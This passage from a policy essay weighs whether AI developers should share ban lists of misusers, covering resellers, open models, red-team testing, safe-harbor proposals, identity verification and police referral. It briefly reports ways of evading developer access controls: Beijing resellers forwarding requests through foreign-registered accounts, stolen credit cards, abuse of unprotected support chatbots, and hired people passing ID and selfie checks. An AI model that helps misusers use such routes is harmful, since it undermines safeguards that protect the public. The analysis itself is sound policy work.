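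The three grounds would have excluded this operation anyway, because it spread propaganda and did not break into networks. That is a drawback, since OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, higher than any it had previously disrupted. Leaving propaganda out is probably still right. Otherwise, developers would have to decide which political campaigns were deceptive enough to list, and people with unpopular opinions would have good reason to fear being listed.

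### Business customers and resellers

Many people use a developer's model through another company's app. Anthropic's policy, for example, applies to people who use its models this way, but Anthropic may not know who they are. If someone misuses a model through a legitimate app, the developer should ask the company that runs the app to remove that user. The developer should add the company to the shared list only if the company's owners took part in the misuse. It should add the user only if the company can confirm who the user is and may lawfully pass on the details.

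This depends on the company in the middle being honest. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to American models. They take payment in yuan and forward each customer's requests to Claude or ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. Other sellers split one personal subscription among many buyers, according to *向AI账号共享灰色交易说“不* (法治日报, 2026), a commentary in China's Legal Daily. A developer that banned such an account for one buyer's crime and added its identifiers to the shared list would learn nothing about the criminal and might accuse the other buyers.

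The details in a ban list entry could also belong to a victim. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation which found that resellers sometimes use stolen credit cards or send requests through other companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots. An entry based on a stolen card would name the card's owner.

OpenAI now requires companies to get its approval before giving others direct access to its models. It could approve only companies that keep records of their users. That would help with legitimate intermediaries, but the tenants in Beijing are unlikely to apply for approval.

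### Open models and developers outside the list

A banned person can also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Koebler reports that after Anthropic and OpenAI restricted reverse engineering, some affected users suggested they were moving to such models. Most of them seem to have been hobbyists trying to repair or modify their own devices, so the companies lost customers they could have kept. A criminal who makes the same move escapes monitoring.

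Open models are not perfect substitutes for closed ones. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that leading Chinese open models still lag behind the best closed models in outside tests. Academics and engineers in China told WIRED that they preferred Claude for programming, despite the trouble of getting access.

How much a ban hinders an offender therefore depends on the task. A fraudster who wants a convincing email can use almost any recent model. Someone looking for unknown flaws in well-defended software has more reason to want the best one. But open models keep improving, and once one of them has a particular capability, a shared ban list can do little more than inconvenience the people on it who want that capability.

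Developers that stay outside the list leave a similar gap, at least if they offer strong models.

### What a list could achieve

A ban list could be worth sharing even if it doesn't stop everyone, because delay can be valuable too. Suppose an intruder needs 40 hours of help from a model, and each of four developers takes ten hours to notice and ban them. Without sharing, the intruder can finish the work by moving from one developer to the next. If the first developer's warning lets each of the others ban the intruder within an hour, the intruder gets at most 13 hours of help. These numbers are invented, and the advantage disappears if the intruder changes every identifier, but changing them for each developer also takes time and money.

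Developers could measure how much a shared entry delays misuse before they put any real person on a list. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a developer suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, then warns them and finally bans them. A red team, a group hired to act like attackers, tests whether it can get past the safeguards. After developer A banned it, the same team could try to continue its project at developer B, sometimes with a shared entry and sometimes without. If the entry made little difference, the case for a list would be weak.

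A second benefit is that one company's findings can help others connect accounts. The Tech Coalition describes a case in which Meta investigated Nigerian accounts used to blackmail people with sexual images and found related Snap accounts. Meta passed the details to Snap, the two companies discussed the case, and Snap added its own findings. At least one other company then recognised similar activity on its platform. A file of jailbreaks could not have enabled this, because the investigators needed to know which accounts to examine.

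Sharing would also help against someone who split a project among several developers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes a user's past interactions with AI models and background information about the user among the things that could help detect misuse. Developer B has neither when the person has just arrived from developer A. However, the list would help link the person's activity across developers only after A had noticed something. To link it earlier, developers would have to exchange information about large numbers of customers whom nobody suspected.

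The argument is strongest for biological weapons. Very few people would be on that part of the list, and helping even one of them could contribute to a great many deaths. Developers might reasonably accept more false alarms there than for password theft, especially if a match led to stricter biological safeguards and a quick review without affecting the rest of the account.

### What a list could cost

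Someone wrongly listed might lose access to all the best models, and a programmer whose employer expects them to use one could lose work. Wrongly listed people might also lose what they had stored in their accounts. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* reported unverified complaints from people who could no longer open their saved chats after OpenAI closed their accounts.

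The list could also discourage people who look for dangerous flaws in the models. Longpre, a researcher at MIT, told WIRED that people keep some flaws secret because they fear a ban or prosecution, according to an excerpt on the MIT Media Lab's website. AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* explains a remedy that Longpre (2024) and co-authors had proposed. Developers would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing models in good faith, as long as the researchers follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws.

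OpenAI bans unsolicited safety testing. A researcher who breaks that rule now risks losing one account. If breaking it were also a ground for listing, the researcher would risk losing accounts with every company that uses the list, and many researchers would sensibly stop testing. The careful list excludes this conduct, but its members would have to resist adding it later.

They might find that difficult, because GIFCT and Lantern both extended their rules after they started, for understandable reasons, and developers have commercial reasons to do the same. OpenAI's policy, in force since 20 November 2026, bans using its models to label, rank or check training data for models meant to replace its own. The ban applies even to someone who does the work for another company and never trains a model. SpaceXSI forbids using its service to develop products that compete with it "directly or indirectly",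 which could cover a lot of ordinary software.

If the list covered "serious breaches of usage policy", the grounds for listing someone would expand whenever a member broadened its policy. Members could prevent this by defining the grounds in the list's own charter and letting independent board members veto new ones. Even these limits might not last after a disaster, when politicians and the public would ask why the companies had not shared more.

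For hacking, these costs may well exceed the benefits, because honest testers and intruders look alike and intruders can use other models. The balance is better for biological weapons, but developers would still need to show that independent reviewers could reliably tell a dangerous request from ordinary research.

### Alternatives to a ban list

Developers could instead share patterns without names, check the identity of people who want risky capabilities, or refer suspects to the police. These measures would affect the three cases differently:

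| Measure | User seeking child-abuse imagery | Security researcher | State-linked group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ban list | Useful if the user keeps an identifier | One mistake could affect several accounts | Finds only reused details |
| Patterns without names | Helps find similar prompts | Accuses nobody, though B could make its own mistake | Best chance of finding the other accounts |
| Identity checks | Little use, since nobody should have this capability | Lets the researcher show credentials in advance | Adds cost, but stand-ins may pass |
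| Referral to the police | Can lead to an arrest | A false report could do great harm | Little chance of arrest if the group's government protects it |

Sharing patterns works well against groups that replace their accounts faster than companies can list them. In February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed attempts to copy their models, according to Just Security. What one company learned about the method could have helped the other two. In August, an alliance of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Its members would report security incidents involving AI agents by set deadlines, and the exchange would look for common features and publish recommendations, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These reports would not need to identify customers. But with patterns, B has to wait until the person does something that fits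 one.

Identity checks reverse the order, because people have to show who they are before they get the risky capability. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels:

| Level | Main purpose | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing | Organisations only |
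| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, after a review with the US government |

An individual applicant needs a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer applications for the first level within two days.

A check like this would have been far better for log4j than a ban followed by an apology. It would help a self-employed penetration tester less, because individuals cannot apply for the level that covers penetration testing. A small firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, so a verified tester could still lose access by mistake.

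A determined group can sometimes defeat the checks. Tom's Hardware reports that suppliers to the reseller market have recruited people in lower-income countries to pass Anthropic's photo-ID and selfie checks in person. The checks still make each account more expensive, and they reduce the number of people who have to prove anything, since most customers never need help breaking into a network.

Unlike developers, the police can, with a court's permission, search a home, seize a computer and obtain records from other companies, and a suspect who is charged can contest the evidence. Referral to the police is therefore the most important response to child abuse and to credible plans for violence. But police action can take months, and the police may never tell B anything. A doubtful referral can also hurt an innocent person more than any ban, so developers would need at least as much evidence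 to refer someone as to add them to a list.
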